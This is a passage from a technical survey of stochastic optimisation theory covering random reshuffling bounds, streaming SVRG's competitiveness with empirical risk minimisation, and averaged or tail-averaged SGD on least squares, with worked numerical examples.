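and the opposite order gives +η² instead. The two pulls cancel except for a remainder of size η², whereas a single random draw displaces w by η. The expected squared error at the end of an epoch settles at η⁴/(1 − (1 − η)⁴). For η = 0.1 this is 0.00029, against 0.053 for draws with replacement, a difference of a factor of 180.

Let V be the variance of the n examples' gradients at a fixed point. The sum of m gradients drawn with replacement has variance mV. Without replacement, the variance is m(n − m)V/(n − 1), which grows to about nV/4 halfway through the epoch and returns to zero at the end.

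Until 2026, theory could exploit this only for tiny steps. For smooth convex losses, K epochs and η at most of order 1/(nL), the known bound on the excess training loss was of order

D²/(ηnK) + η²nLσ*².

With 100,000 examples and L = 1, the step could be no larger than about 0.00001. An epoch then moves the parameters about as far as one step of gradient descent, so the guarantee was weak. If all examples share a minimiser, the guarantee was LD²/K, which is n times worse than the one for sampling with replacement.

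In June 2026 Liu, in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed the restriction. For every constant step up to 1/(6L), the average of all iterates satisfies

E[Pₙ(w̄)] − Pₙ(ŵ) ≤ 6D²/(ηnK) + 51 · min{1, ηnL} · ησ*².

The minimum is at most 1, so up to a constant factor the bound is never worse than the one for sampling with replacement, D²/(ηnK) + ησ*², and it is better once η is below 1/(nL). Liu did not try to optimise the constant, which is 51.

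The proof is difficult because the loss on the next example is no longer an unbiased estimate of Pₙ at the current point. Liu compares the real epoch with an imaginary one in which the example at position i has traded places with an earlier one. The two runs take a gradient step of size η on different examples at the earlier position, then use the same examples until position i. Gradient steps on a smooth convex loss never push two points further apart if η is at most 2/L, so the swap changes the parameters by at most η times a difference of two gradients. Averaging over all possible swaps bounds the bias by a term of the same order as the ordinary noise of SGD. A separate argument that treats each epoch as one long step gives the better bound for small η.

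With the best constant step for each method, Liu's guarantee for reshuffling becomes better than the one for sampling with replacement only when the number of epochs K exceeds nL²D²/σ*². With L, D and σ* all equal to 1, that is 100,000 epochs for 100,000 examples. Before that, the guarantee only matches the one for sampling with replacement. The November follow-up extends the result to all steps below 2/L and gives lower bounds for the average iterate that match, up to constant factors, for steps up to 1/L. On the worst smooth convex problem, reshuffling therefore has no advantage in the first epochs. The faster convergence seen in practice must come from properties that this class of problems does not require.

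De Sa had found in 2020 that reshuffling can do worse than sampling with replacement. He constructed four losses in three dimensions with a common minimiser. On these losses, SGD with replacement eventually reaches the minimum exactly, with probability one, while reshuffled SGD never does. Liu points out that this example concerns the last iterate on one problem. It does not contradict a comparison of worst cases or settle which method has the smaller expected error on those four losses.

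Strong convexity is one property that lets reshuffling help early. Up to logarithms and problem constants, the excess training loss after T = nK steps falls like 1/T for sampling with replacement and like n/T² for reshuffling. Li (2026), in *Centered Permutation Prefixes for SGD with Random Reshuffling*, proves the faster rate 1/T² + n²/T³ for an average loss with a Lipschitz Hessian, which matches the known lower bound for quadratics. For 100,000 examples and ten epochs, the three rates are 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸. The omitted constants matter. With a fixed step size, Li's theorem requires at least 128κ² log T epochs, or about 310,000 for κ = 10. A second theorem, for convex losses and decreasing step sizes, holds for any number of epochs if the iterates stay bounded.

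Even these rates are polynomial in 1/ε, so reshuffled SGD needs far more gradient evaluations than SVRG to reach very accurate solutions. In the follow-up paper, Liu restarts reshuffled SGD from its own average every few epochs, under a condition slightly weaker than strong convexity. For small ε, the number of gradient evaluations still grows like 1/√ε, times a logarithm.

Liu's bounds all apply to an average of the iterates, but most users keep the final iterate. For smooth convex losses, guarantees for the final iterate still required step sizes of order 1/(nL), with an extra logarithmic factor. *Large-Step Last-Iterate Convergence of Random-Reshuffling Stochastic Gradient Descent* (October 2026) examines whether the factor 1/n can be removed for the final iterate too.

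## Frostig and colleagues: matching the empirical risk minimiser in one pass, 2014 to 2015

SVRG and its relatives need many passes over a stored training set to reach the ERM. Averaged SGD matches the ERM's excess risk of σ²/n in a single pass, but Polyak and Juditsky proved this only in the limit of large n. Frostig and colleagues designed a different one-pass algorithm and proved bounds for finite n. Their paper came out in 2014, and they presented it at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2015.

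### The competitive ratio

Let w_out be the parameters that a one-pass algorithm returns after n examples, and let ŵ be the ERM on the same number of examples. Frostig and colleagues judge the algorithm by the ratio

(E[P(ŵ)] − P(w*)) / (E[P(w_out)] − P(w*)).

A ratio of ½ means that the algorithm has twice the ERM's excess risk. Frostig and colleagues want the ratio to approach 1 quickly on every sufficiently regular problem.

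Bounds of order 1/n cannot show that an algorithm matches the empirical risk minimiser, because they leave out constant factors. Zhang and Li (2024), in *Enhancing Stochastic Optimization for Statistical Efficiency Using ROOT-SGD with Diminishing Stepsize*, give the example of an algorithm that discards a random half of its data. Its competitive ratio tends to ½, but a guarantee "up to constants" cannot distinguish it from an algorithm that uses all the data.

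One could also store the data and compute the ERM with SVRG. Frostig and colleagues see several obstacles to proving that this is competitive for a similar amount of computation. Matching σ²/n requires an optimisation error of order 1/n, which takes SVRG and similar methods at least about log n passes, or 14 for a million examples. The condition number of the empirical risk may differ from that of P, and one also needs an argument connecting the training loss with the loss on new data. Working on a series of growing subsets would not save memory, since the last subset is a constant fraction of the data. Frostig and colleagues conjecture that the missing arguments exist, but their own algorithm does not need them because every example it draws is new.

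### Streaming SVRG

The algorithm, *streaming SVRG*, works in stages. It starts stage s from a snapshot w̃_s and does the following:

1. Draw a batch of k_s fresh examples and average their gradients at the snapshot. Call the average ĝ_s.
2. Pick a whole number m̃ at random between 1 and m.
3. Starting from w̃_s, take m̃ steps w(t+1) = w(t) − η(∇ℓ(w(t); z_t) − ∇ℓ(w̃_s; z_t) + ĝ_s), with a fresh example z_t for each.
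4. Use the last point as the next snapshot, and make the next batch b times as large.

The batches grow from stage to stage, while η and m stay fixed. In ordinary SVRG, ĝ_s is the exact gradient of the training loss. Here it estimates ∇P(w̃_s), and with an infinitely large batch the algorithm would be SVRG on the population risk. The algorithm stores only a few vectors the length of w. Many machines can share the work of computing the batch gradient, because it is a sum of independent terms at a fixed point, and after enough stages the batches contain most of the data. The algorithm uses a random stopping index m̃ because the proof bounds the average excess risk of the m iterates, which equals the expected excess risk of an iterate picked at random.

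The example of estimating a mean shows what a stage does. With the loss ½(w − z)² and a batch mean z̄, the corrected gradient is

(w − z_t) − (w̃_s − z_t) + (w̃_s − z̄) = w − z̄.

The example z_t cancels, so each step moves directly towards z̄. A stage therefore returns roughly the mean of its own batch, and earlier batches have little effect on the result. With b = 3 the last batch holds about two thirds of all the batch data, so after many stages the excess risk is 1.5 times that of the sample mean. In general the factor is b/(b − 1), which is about 1.03 for b = 40.

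A quadratic P with Hessian H behaves similarly. Let r = ĝ_s − ∇P(w̃_s) be the error in the batch gradient. The corrected gradient at w has mean ∇P(w) + r, which is zero at w* − H⁻¹r, so the steps move towards that point. The excess risk there is ½rᵀH⁻¹r. If the snapshot is close to w*, r is an average of k_s independent vectors with mean zero and covariance V, and the expected excess risk is σ²/k_s, the limiting excess risk of the ERM on the k_s examples in the batch.

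### A guarantee within a factor α

The first theorem assumes that P is μ-strongly convex and twice differentiable, and that the loss on every example is convex and L-smooth. Smoothness makes the noise in the corrected steps shrink near w*, as in SVRG.

Strong convexity limits the damage from r, which is the same in every step of a stage and does not average out. Let α be the smallest number such that the curvature of P at w* is, in every direction, at most α times its curvature at any other point. For least squares the curvature is the same everywhere and α = 1. In general α lies between 1 and κ. Write ‖v‖²_A for vᵀAv. The curvature bound gives

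P(w*) ≥ P(w) + ⟨∇P(w), w* − w⟩ + (1/2α)‖w − w*‖²_H.

When the proof expands the squared distance to w*, r contributes a term −2η⟨r, w − w*⟩. Since 2|⟨r, w − w*⟩| is at most (1/α)‖w − w*‖²_H + α‖r‖²_{H⁻¹}, the curvature term in the inequality above offsets the part that depends on w, leaving an error term of α‖r‖²_{H⁻¹}.

Adding up the steps of a stage gives a recursion for Δ_s, the expected excess risk of the snapshot w̃_s:

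Δ_{s+1} ≤ (1/(1 − 4ηL)) · [ (1/(μηm) + 4ηL) Δ_s + ((α + 2ηL)/k_s) · (√(κΔ_s) + σ)² ].

The first term in the square brackets is the remainder of the old error. The second comes from the error in the batch gradient. It is ασ²/k_s plus a correction, which is needed because the algorithm computes the batch gradient at w̃_s, where the noise differs from the noise at w*. The correction is small if κΔ_s is well below σ².

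To turn this into a bound in n, Frostig and colleagues choose a whole-number target p ≥ 2 for how fast the starting error should fade and a growth factor b ≥ 3. They set ηL = 1/(20b^(p+1)), m = 400κb^(2p+2) and a first batch of k₀ = 20ακb^(p+1). Each stage then shrinks the old error by at least b^(p+1) while the batches grow by b. Their Corollary 2.1 states that for n ≥ b^(p²+6p)κ,

E[P(w_out)] − P(w*) ≤ [ (1 + 4/b)√α σ/√n + √(Δ₀/(n/(ακ))^p) ]².

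The first term inside the brackets comes from the batch noise, and its square is the ERM's σ²/n times α(1 + 4/b)². With α = 1, a large b brings this factor close to 1. The other term comes from the starting point and decays like (n/(ακ))^(−p). The appendix proof has α where the corollary has √α, but the stage bound supports the corollary.

If b is fixed, the ratio stays below 1 however large n becomes. To remove this gap, Frostig and colleagues use a batch of 4^s · s! · k₀ examples, 4^s m steps, and a step size of η/2^s in stage s. Each batch is 4s times as large as the one before, so the share of the data in the last batch tends to 1, and so does the ratio. The influence of the starting point falls faster than any power of n.

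### Removing the factor α

For losses other than the squared loss, α can be large. In logistic regression with a single feature equal to 1, evenly split labels and a penalty λw², the minimiser is w* = 0. The curvature there is ¼ + 2λ, but it falls towards 2λ far from the origin. With λ = 0.01, α is 13.5. The bound in Corollary 2.1 is then more than 13 times the ERM's excess risk, even though curvature far from w* should not matter once the iterates are close to it.

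Frostig and colleagues use *self-concordance* to show that it stops mattering. A function of one variable is M-self-concordant if its third derivative is at most M times its second derivative to the power 3/2, so that its curvature cannot change abruptly relative to its size. For several variables the condition must hold along every line. It implies that the previous inequality holds with

α(w) = (1 + M‖w − w*‖_H)²

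in place of α. This tends to 1 as w approaches w*.

The iterates and r depend on each other, however. A batch with an unusually large error r also sends the iterates further from w*, where α(w) is larger. The two factors in α(w)‖r‖² therefore grow together, and bounding the expectation of their product takes an assumption on fourth moments:

E‖∇ℓ(w*; z)‖⁴ ≤ C · (E‖∇ℓ(w*; z)‖²)².

If only one example in a thousand has a nonzero gradient at w*, and those gradients all have the same length, then C is 1,000 and the theorem requires batches of at least 10C = 10,000 examples. Frostig and colleagues state the condition for the ordinary length of the gradient, but their proof applies it to the length weighted by H⁻¹, so C should be defined using the weighted length.

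The proof has two phases, as does the standard analysis of Newton's method. While the batches are small, it uses the global bound α ≤ κ, and the excess risk may be about 3κ times σ²/k_s. Once k_s exceeds (Mσ + 1)²k₀, the iterates are so close to w* that α(w) is nearly 1, and from then on each stage adds noise of only about σ²/k_s. The remaining error from the first phase fades geometrically. With k₀ equal to the larger of 400κ²b^(2p+3) and 10C, the result is Corollary 2.2:

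E[P(w_out)] − P(w*) ≤ [ (1 + 5/b)σ/√n + (2 + 5/b)(√κ σ/√n) · min{1, (n/(2(Mσ + 1)²k₀))^(−p/2)} + √(Δ₀/(n/(2k₀))^(p+1)) ]².

The leading term no longer contains α. The middle term is the remainder of the first phase, and the last is the effect of the starting point.

The first batch now grows with κ². To show that the iterates are close to w*, the proof bounds their expected squared distance ‖w − w*‖²_H by 3κΔ_s + 6κ²‖r‖²_{H⁻¹}. Since ‖r‖²_{H⁻¹} is of order σ²/k_s, this bound makes M times the distance small only if k_s is much larger than M²σ²κ². Frostig and colleagues write that they did not fully optimise the time to enter the second phase and conjecture that the algorithm does better.

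### How quickly the ERM reaches σ²/n

Frostig and colleagues bound the ERM's excess risk from below as well as bounding the algorithm's error. The lower bound is needed because an algorithm with an excess risk of σ²/n would not be competitive with the ERM if the ERM did much better than σ²/n at realistic sample sizes.

They assume that w is confined to a closed and bounded set with w* in its interior, that P has positive curvature at w*, and that the losses are convex with bounded first, second and third derivatives. If n is large enough, Corollary 2.3 gives

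(1 − ε)σ²/n ≤ E[P(ŵ)] − P(w*) ≤ (1 + ε)σ²/n + (max P − P(w*))/n^p,

where ε is a problem-dependent constant times √(p log(dn)/n), and p ≥ 2 is again free to choose. The full theorem subtracts one more small term from the lower bound. The proof makes the usual derivation of σ²/n quantitative, using concentration inequalities for random matrices to show that the Hessian of the empirical risk near w* is within a relative error of order ε of H.

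The upper bound needs the bounded set because the ERM occasionally fails badly. If a feature is 0 for half of all examples, it is 0 for the whole sample with probability 2^(−n), and then every value of its weight minimises the training loss. Without a limit on w, these rare samples can make the expected excess risk infinite. Jiang and Pananjady (2026), in *Instance-optimal stochastic convex optimization*, confirm that the ERM's expected squared distance from w* can be infinite even on problems where its distribution approaches the usual normal limit.

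Ostrovskii and Bach (2018) later worked out, in *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance*, how many examples the ERM for logistic regression needs to come within a constant factor of its limiting rate. For light-tailed features, this number is of order max(ρσ², d log d), up to logarithms in the confidence level, where ρ compares the covariance of the features with the curvature at w*. For Gaussian features, ρ is at most of order 1 + ‖w*‖³, where the norm is weighted by the features' covariance. The condition number does not appear, because rescaling a feature does not change the ERM's predictions.

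### Least squares

For least squares, Frostig and colleagues use the loss (y − ⟨x, w⟩)² without the factor ½, which doubles σ². If y equals ⟨x, w*⟩ plus independent noise, then

σ² = d × noise variance.

With 100 features, noise variance 1 and a million examples, the benchmark σ²/n is 0.0001.

The formula changes if the linear model is wrong. Let Σ be the second-moment matrix of the features, E[xxᵀ]. In general

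σ² = E[(y − ⟨x, w*⟩)² ‖x‖²_{Σ⁻¹}],

which splits into a part from the noise in y and a part from the error of the best linear fit, both weighted towards unusual x. Suppose x is a standard normal variable and y = x² exactly. The best slope is then 0 and the mean squared residual is 3, but σ² is E[x⁶] = 15. Independent noise of the same size would give only 3.

Since α = 1, Corollary 2.1 is enough here. The condition number κ is the largest value of ‖x‖² divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, and is at least d, as with SVRG. The ERM depends instead on κ̃, which bounds ‖x‖²_{Σ⁻¹}. Estimating the ERM's excess risk as σ²/n gives a relative error of order √(κ̃ log(dn)/n).

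κ can be much larger than κ̃. Suppose one feature is ±1 and another is ±0.01, with independent signs. Then κ is about 10,000 but κ̃ is 2. The ERM has an excess risk close to σ²/n after a few hundred examples, whereas the guarantee for streaming SVRG starts only at a multiple of 10,000 examples. Now suppose x is one of two perpendicular unit vectors, and the second occurs with probability 1/10,000. Both κ and κ̃ are then 10,000. After 10,000 examples, there is still a 37% chance that the second vector has never occurred, in which case no method can estimate its weight. So some problems require a sample larger than κ whatever the method, while on others only the one-pass algorithm needs one.

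At about the same time, Dieuleveut and Bach independently proved that averaged SGD with a constant step size also competes with the ERM on least squares.

### Logistic regression

The logistic loss is not strictly self-concordant, because its third derivative is bounded by the second derivative itself rather than by the second derivative raised to the power 3/2. Frostig and colleagues show that it satisfies the weaker inequality their proof needs, with M = α E‖x‖³_{H⁻¹}. With d independent features of ±1 and predictions near ½, H is about a quarter of the identity matrix, so M is at least about 8d^1.5, and σ is √(d/2). The batch size at which the second phase begins is multiplied by (Mσ + 1)², which is already at least 320,000 for d = 10.

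Frostig and colleagues add a penalty λ‖w‖² to make the loss strongly convex and take μ = λ, so κ depends on λ. If the features have length at most 1, L = 1, b = 3 and p = 2, the first batch needs at least 874,800/λ² examples. A dataset of 100 million examples is large enough only if λ is at least 0.094. At that strength, the minimiser of the penalised loss has length at most 2.7, because its penalty cannot exceed log 2, the loss at w = 0. Statisticians usually let λ shrink as n grows. If λ is 1/√n or smaller, the first batch needs more examples than the whole dataset contains, whatever the value of n.

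### Testing the constants

Frostig and colleagues write that their algorithm is competitive once n is "slightly larger than a constant times κ". The constant in Corollary 2.1 is b^(p²+6p), which is very large, though it doesn't depend on the problem or n. The table uses p = 2, the smallest value allowed, and α = 1. The last column gives the factor b/(b − 1) from the mean-estimation example.

| b | Guaranteed multiple of σ²/n | Smallest n | Multiple for a mean, many stages |
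|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.4 | 4.3 × 10⁷ κ | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 10¹⁶ κ | 1.11 |
| 40 | 1.2 | 4.3 × 10²⁵ κ | 1.03 |

Even in the easiest case, κ = 1, a guarantee within 21% of the ERM's rate would need 4 × 10²⁵ examples. At κ = 100, the guarantee of 5.4 times the ERM's rate needs more than four billion examples.

The proof assumes even more, since it requires more than p² + 6p stages, or at least 17 for p = 2. The corollary treats this as a consequence of the condition on n, but with b = 3 the schedule passes 43 million κ examples in stage 11 and has used about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ κ by the end of stage 17. The conclusion still holds, because iterating the stage bound directly for eleven stages gives about 1.7σ²/n, which is better than the corollary's 5.4σ²/n.

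The stage bound also permits much shorter runs. One possible schedule has nine stages with batches of 400κ, up to 400κ steps each and ηL = 1/40. Two more stages follow with batches of 3,000κ and 9,000κ, up to 3,000κ steps each and ηL = 1/100. If the initial excess risk is 1,000σ²/κ, the stage bound guarantees 4.9σ²/n after 25,200κ examples, about 1,700 times fewer than the corollary requires. Frostig and colleagues state that they have not optimised the constants, and most of the 43 million is slack. The stage bound still requires a sample size thousands of times κ, and these guarantees do not show how the algorithm behaves in practice.

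For losses other than the squared loss, the constants are worse. With b = 3, p = 2 and κ = 100, the first batch in Corollary 2.2 has at least 8.7 billion examples, and the leading factor is 7.1. Li, Mou and colleagues (2020) noted in *ROOT-SGD* that this method's finite-sample rates can depend more strongly on the condition number than those of plain SGD.

### Two gradients from one example

Streaming SVRG computes the gradient on the same example at two points, w(t) and w̃_s, so it falls outside the oracle model of Nemirovski and Yudin, in which each query returns a stochastic gradient at a single point.

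The method depends on computing both gradients on the same example. If the two gradients in the mean example came from different examples, z and z′, their difference would be w − w̃_s + z′ − z, whose variance is twice that of a single gradient, and the correction would be useless. Someone with stored or streamed data can evaluate the loss on an example at any parameter value. Robbins and Monro's experimenter could not, because a subject who has received one dose cannot be tested afresh at another.

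The coin-toss lower bounds still apply despite the extra query. The correction allows a constant step size and makes the noise shrink near w*, which is how the starting error can fall so fast. It requires at most two gradients per example.

### Comparison with averaged SGD

Frostig and colleagues compare their method with the other one-pass algorithms that they credit with a constant competitive ratio. For general problems, they list averaged SGD with steps of order n^(−c), where ½ < c < 1. They describe its dependence on the starting error as unknown and say it lacks a finite-sample analysis. For linear regression, they list averaged SGD with a constant step, which has a finite-sample analysis, but the effect of the starting error decays no faster than 1/n². Their own method uses a constant step on general problems, and the effect of the starting error decays faster than any fixed power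 of 1/n.

The comparison leaves out Moulines and Bach's 2011 bounds for averaged SGD on smooth, strongly convex problems. Frostig and colleagues mention these bounds in the text, but say they either miss the ERM's rate or let the starting error enter at leading order. But later work by Zhang and Li, and by Li and colleagues, credits Moulines and Bach with the optimal leading constant. Zhang and Li give the size of the remaining terms as n^(−7/6). Moulines and Bach's bound is on the squared distance to w*, whereas Frostig and colleagues bound the excess risk. Their claim to the first finite-sample analysis for general problems therefore needs qualifying in light of this earlier bound.

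Jiang and Pananjady tested how many examples averaged SGD needs before its errors follow their limiting normal distribution. They used a quadratic in two parameters with curvatures ζ² and 1, and chose the noise so that the limiting covariance H⁻¹VH⁻¹ is the identity matrix for every ζ. In 10,000 simulated runs with ζ² = 20, the errors began to resemble the limiting distribution only after about a million examples. With n = 200ζ² examples, the scaled errors grew with ζ instead of staying constant.

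Part of this delay is unavoidable. Jiang and Pananjady prove that if n is below a constant times ζ², no reasonable algorithm can have finite error on this family. Above that threshold, their lower bound on n times the squared error no longer depends on ζ. Their method VISOR, which also uses variance reduction, stays within a constant factor of this bound once n exceeds ζ² by a logarithmic factor. In simulations with n = 200ζ², its errors were roughly normal at every ζ they tried. They note that the leading term in streaming SVRG's bound can come arbitrarily close to the ERM's, but the higher-order terms can be much larger until n is very large. VISOR's guarantee holds only up to an unspecified constant, so it does not establish a competitive ratio of 1.

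### The companion paper on the training loss

The same four researchers also worked on the problem of minimising the training loss itself. Frostig, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Un-regularizing*, analyse the recipe that accelerates SVRG by adding a quadratic penalty with a moving centre. It builds on the *proximal point* method, which minimises a function F by repeatedly minimising

F(w) + (λ/2)‖w − v‖²,

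where v is the solution from the previous round. The penalty does not bias the final answer, because its centre v moves along with the solution. For F(w) = ½μw² and λ = 99μ, each round multiplies w by 0.99, so reducing the error by a factor of e takes about 100 rounds. Adding momentum between the rounds reduces the number to the order of the square root, or about ten.

Solving each round exactly would take too long, and the paper's contribution is to show how much accuracy is enough. Its main theorem requires the inner solver to reduce the error of that round's regularised problem by a factor of 4((2λ + μ)/μ)^1.5, which is about 11,000 in this example. A method such as SVRG can do this quickly because its error falls exponentially. The number of rounds is then of order √(λ/μ) times the logarithm of the overall improvement.

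For linear models with d parameters, the total running time is nd√κ log(1/ε) up to further logarithms, against ndκ log(1/ε) for SVRG alone. Here κ is n times smaller than the κ used so far, because the paper minimises the sum of the n losses instead of their average, which makes μ n times larger. With the earlier κ, the time is d√(nκ) log(1/ε), the accelerated rate for finite sums.

Earlier accelerated methods, such as an accelerated form of SDCA, could solve only problems with an explicit penalty. Their running time grew without limit as the penalty shrank, even if the loss was strongly convex without it. Lin and colleagues independently obtained results similar to those of Frostig and colleagues in the same year.

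## Plain SGD on least squares, 2013 to 2026

Streaming SVRG computes two gradients on each example, and its guarantee applies only to very large samples. For the squared loss, plain SGD with a constant step and averaged iterates also comes within a small factor of the ERM. It computes one gradient per example, and its guarantees hold at realistic sample sizes.

The loss in this section is ½(y − ⟨x, w⟩)², so the Hessian is H = E[xxᵀ], with smallest eigenvalue μ. If the residual ε = y − ⟨x, w*⟩ is independent of x, with mean zero and variance s², then the linear model is correct and the ERM's limiting excess risk is σ²/n = ds²/(2n).

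### Separating the starting error from the noise

Substituting for y in the SGD update gives

w(t+1) − w* = A_t (w(t) − w*) + η ε_t x_t, with A_t = I − η x_t x_tᵀ.

Applying this repeatedly from the start gives

w(t+1) − w* = A_t ⋯ A₁ (w(1) − w*) + η (ε_t x_t + A_t ε_{t−1} x_{t−1} + … + A_t ⋯ A₂ ε₁ x₁).

The term with w(1) is the *bias*, the error SGD would have if the labels contained no noise. The rest is the *variance*, the error of a run that starts at w*. The error of an average of the iterates splits in the same way.

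The excess risk is ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*). Expanding it gives the excess risk of the bias part, that of the variance part, and cross terms that each contain a single ε. If the linear model is correct, the cross terms average to zero, so the excess risk is on average exactly the sum of the two parts. If the model is wrong, ε_t depends on x_t, which also appears in A_t, so the cross terms may not average to zero. Défossez and Bach (2014) note in *Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square* that the excess risk is then at most twice the sum of the two parts.

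The earlier identity for averaged SGD on a quadratic assumed that the noise does not depend on w. Here the curvature is itself random, because each example shows only x_t x_tᵀ instead of H. This "feature noise" shrinks as w approaches w*, but it limits the step size. Let R² be the smallest number for which E[‖x‖²xxᵀ] is at most R²H in every direction. If every x has length at most r, R² is at most r². Without label noise, a step from w* + u leads to an expected squared distance of

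‖u‖² − 2η uᵀHu + η² uᵀE[‖x‖²xxᵀ]u ≤ (1 − ημ)‖u‖² for η ≤ 1/R².

With η = 1/R², each step therefore multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − 1/κ, where κ = R²/μ. Défossez and Bach determine exactly which step sizes keep the second moments bounded, and none exceeds 2 divided by the sum of the eigenvalues of H. The limit for gradient descent is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, so with 100 equally scaled, uncorrelated features, SGD's limit is at least 100 times smaller.

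### Averaging with a constant step

On a quadratic, the average of the iterates approaches w* even with a constant step, as the earlier identity showed. Bach and Moulines (2013), in *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)*, proved that for η < 1/R² the average of all n iterates satisfies

E[P(w̄)] − P(w*) ≤ (1/2n) · [ s√d/(1 − √(ηR²)) + RD/√(ηR²) ]².

This bound does not contain μ, so it holds even if some directions are almost flat. As η shrinks, the noise term approaches the ERM's rate, but the starting term grows.

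Défossez and Bach found that for any fixed problem the starting error eventually falls faster than 1/n. Along a direction of curvature h, a starting error e shrinks on average by a factor 1 − ηh per step. Its values over the whole run add up to about e/(ηh), and averaging divides this by n. For small steps the two parts of the excess risk are therefore about

bias: (w(1) − w*)ᵀH⁻¹(w(1) − w*)/(2η²n²), variance: σ²/n.

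They also studied drawing some examples more often than others, with weights that keep the objective unchanged. This allows larger steps and helps considerably while the bias dominates, but it helps little once the variance dominates.

Dieuleveut and Bach (2014), in *Non-parametric Stochastic Approximation with Large Step-sizes*, extended the analysis to kernel regression, where there can be infinitely many features and the curvatures tend to zero. One pass of averaged SGD, with large enough steps and no penalty on w, attains the optimal rates in a range of such problems. The step size replaces the penalty because, in n steps, SGD makes little progress along directions whose curvature is well below 1/(ηn).

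Averaging from the start slows convergence because the early iterates stay in the average. *Beating SGD Saturation with Tail-Averaging and Minibatching* (Mücke, Neu and Rosasco, 2019) shows that this happens even with exact gradients. In kernel regression, the slowdown stops the rate from improving once the target is smooth enough. In one case, the paper's bounds are n^(−2/3) for the full average and n^(−3/4) for an average of only the later iterates.

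### Tail averaging and the Markov-chain proof

Jain, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Parallelizing Stochastic Gradient Descent for Least Squares Regression*, analysed a tail average that discards the first m iterates. If the linear model is correct and η = 1/R², the excess risk is at most

(2κ²/(n − m)²) · e^(−m/κ) · Δ₀ + 4ds²/(n − m),

where Δ₀ is the excess risk at the start. The starting error now falls exponentially during the discarded steps. The benchmark they state for the ERM omits a factor of ½, so their noise term is eight times the ERM's rate for n − m examples, rather than four.

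Jain, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *A Markov Chain Theory Approach to Characterizing the Minimax Optimality*, gave a shorter proof with better constants. With a constant step, the next iterate depends only on the current one and a fresh example, so the iterates form a Markov chain. Start the chain at w*, so that only the variance part remains. The covariance of the iterates then grows towards a limit C that satisfies

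HC + CH = η E[(xᵀCx)xxᵀ] + ηV,

where V is the covariance of the gradients at w*. The left side is the pull back towards w*. On the right are the feature noise and the label noise.

Iterates k steps apart are correlated through the factor (I − ηH)^k, and these factors add up to (ηH)⁻¹ over all k. It follows that the average of N iterates has an excess risk of at most tr(C)/(ηN), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Multiplying the equation for C by H⁻¹ and taking traces gives, without the feature noise, tr(C) = (η/2)tr(H⁻¹V) = ησ². The step size cancels and the bound is σ²/N, the ERM's rate. Feature noise and the starting error bring the full bound to

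[ √(½ e^(−ημm) R²D²) + √( (1 + ρηR²/(1 − ηR²)) · σ²/(n − m) ) ]².

(The theorem as printed misplaces the first square root, but the proof supports this form.) For a correct model, ρ = 1, and with η = 1/(2R²) the noise term is 2σ²/(n − m).

### A worked example

This example has d = 100, κ = 1,000, n = 100,000 and noise variance 1, which gives the ERM an excess risk of 0.0005. The features are independent and normal, 50 with variance 1 and 50 with variance 0.0547, so R² is 54.7. The starting excess risk is 1, all of it in the flat, low-variance directions, and the step size η is 1/(2R²). The table gives the approximate excess risk as a multiple of the ERM's, calculated from the equations for the second moments.

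| SGD returns | From the start | From noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all iterates | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Average of the last 90% | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average of the last half | 0.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Last iterate | 0.0 | 320 | 320 |

Discarding 10% of the iterates removes the starting error and adds little noise. A step ten times smaller would bring the noise in the full average close to the ERM's level, but the starting error would then be about 80 times the ERM's excess risk.

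The guarantees are looser than these values. For the average of the last half, the Markov-chain bound gives 4 times the ERM's excess risk, and the 2016 bound, with its larger step, gives 16 times. Bach and Moulines' bound gives about 120 times for the full average with η = 1/(4R²), because it does not use μ. At this κ, the best streaming SVRG schedule in the previous section needed 25 million examples for a guarantee of 4.9 times.

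### Mini-batches

A mini-batch step averages the gradients of b examples at the same point, which separate processors can compute at the same time. Averaging reduces the feature noise and so allows a larger step. For a correct model, the 2016 paper by Jain and colleagues uses

η = b/(R² + (b − 1)λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H.

The step size grows almost in proportion to the batch size b until b reaches about 1 + R²/λ, so up to that point b times fewer steps achieve nearly the same error with the same number of examples. Beyond that, the step size approaches 1/λ, the usual step size for gradient descent, and larger batches waste examples as long as the starting error dominates.

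In the worked example the batch-size threshold is about 56, so SGD can process the 100,000 examples in about 1,800 steps. Batches of 1,000 would leave only 100 steps. Even with half of those discarded, the bound on the starting error would be 0.02, more than 40 times the ERM's excess risk.

Jain and colleagues tested the threshold in simulations with 50 normal features whose variances fell like 1/k, which put the threshold at 11. Batches of 11 reached the same error as single examples in about a tenth of the steps, while batches of 22 and 50 did worse. Large batches do no harm once the starting error is gone, so the paper also proposes doubling the batch size in stages and averaging only at the end. This method takes close to the same number of steps as gradient descent but still uses each example only once.

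Another way to use many machines is to run SGD separately on each and average the results. This divides the error due to noise by the number of machines, but each machine must still run long enough to make the error due to the starting point small.

### When the linear model is wrong

If the model is wrong, the gradient noise V need not be proportional to H. The factor ρ in the Markov-chain bound is d times the largest eigenvalue of H^(−½)VH^(−½), divided by the sum of its eigenvalues. It lies between 1 and d, and is large when most of the noise falls in a few directions. Feature noise then spreads the error to other directions, because an error along one direction makes the prediction wrong and the update moves w along all of x. Keeping the bound's noise term within a factor of 2 of the ERM's rate requires η = 1/(2ρR²), so the effect of the starting point decays ρ times more slowly.

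The smaller step is sometimes unavoidable. In the 2016 paper, Jain and colleagues construct a problem with normal features. One direction has curvature 1 and the others 1/d, and half of the noise, measured relative to H, lies in the first direction. With d = 100, SGD can match the ERM's rate up to a constant only with steps below about 0.04. With a correct model and the same features, the limit is about 0.97. Streaming SVRG can use the same step size in both cases.

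### Cutting the step geometrically

Most practitioners return the last iterate, which a constant step leaves far from w*. Collins–Woodfin and Paquette (2023), in *High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares*, derived the whole risk curve for problems in which n and d grow together. For d uncorrelated features of variance 1 and a step of γ/d, their equation gives a last iterate whose excess risk settles at

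(s²/2) · γ/(2 − γ),

and approaches this level like e^(−γ(2−γ)t/d). The starting error fades fastest at γ = 1, where the remaining excess risk equals the irreducible noise s²/2.

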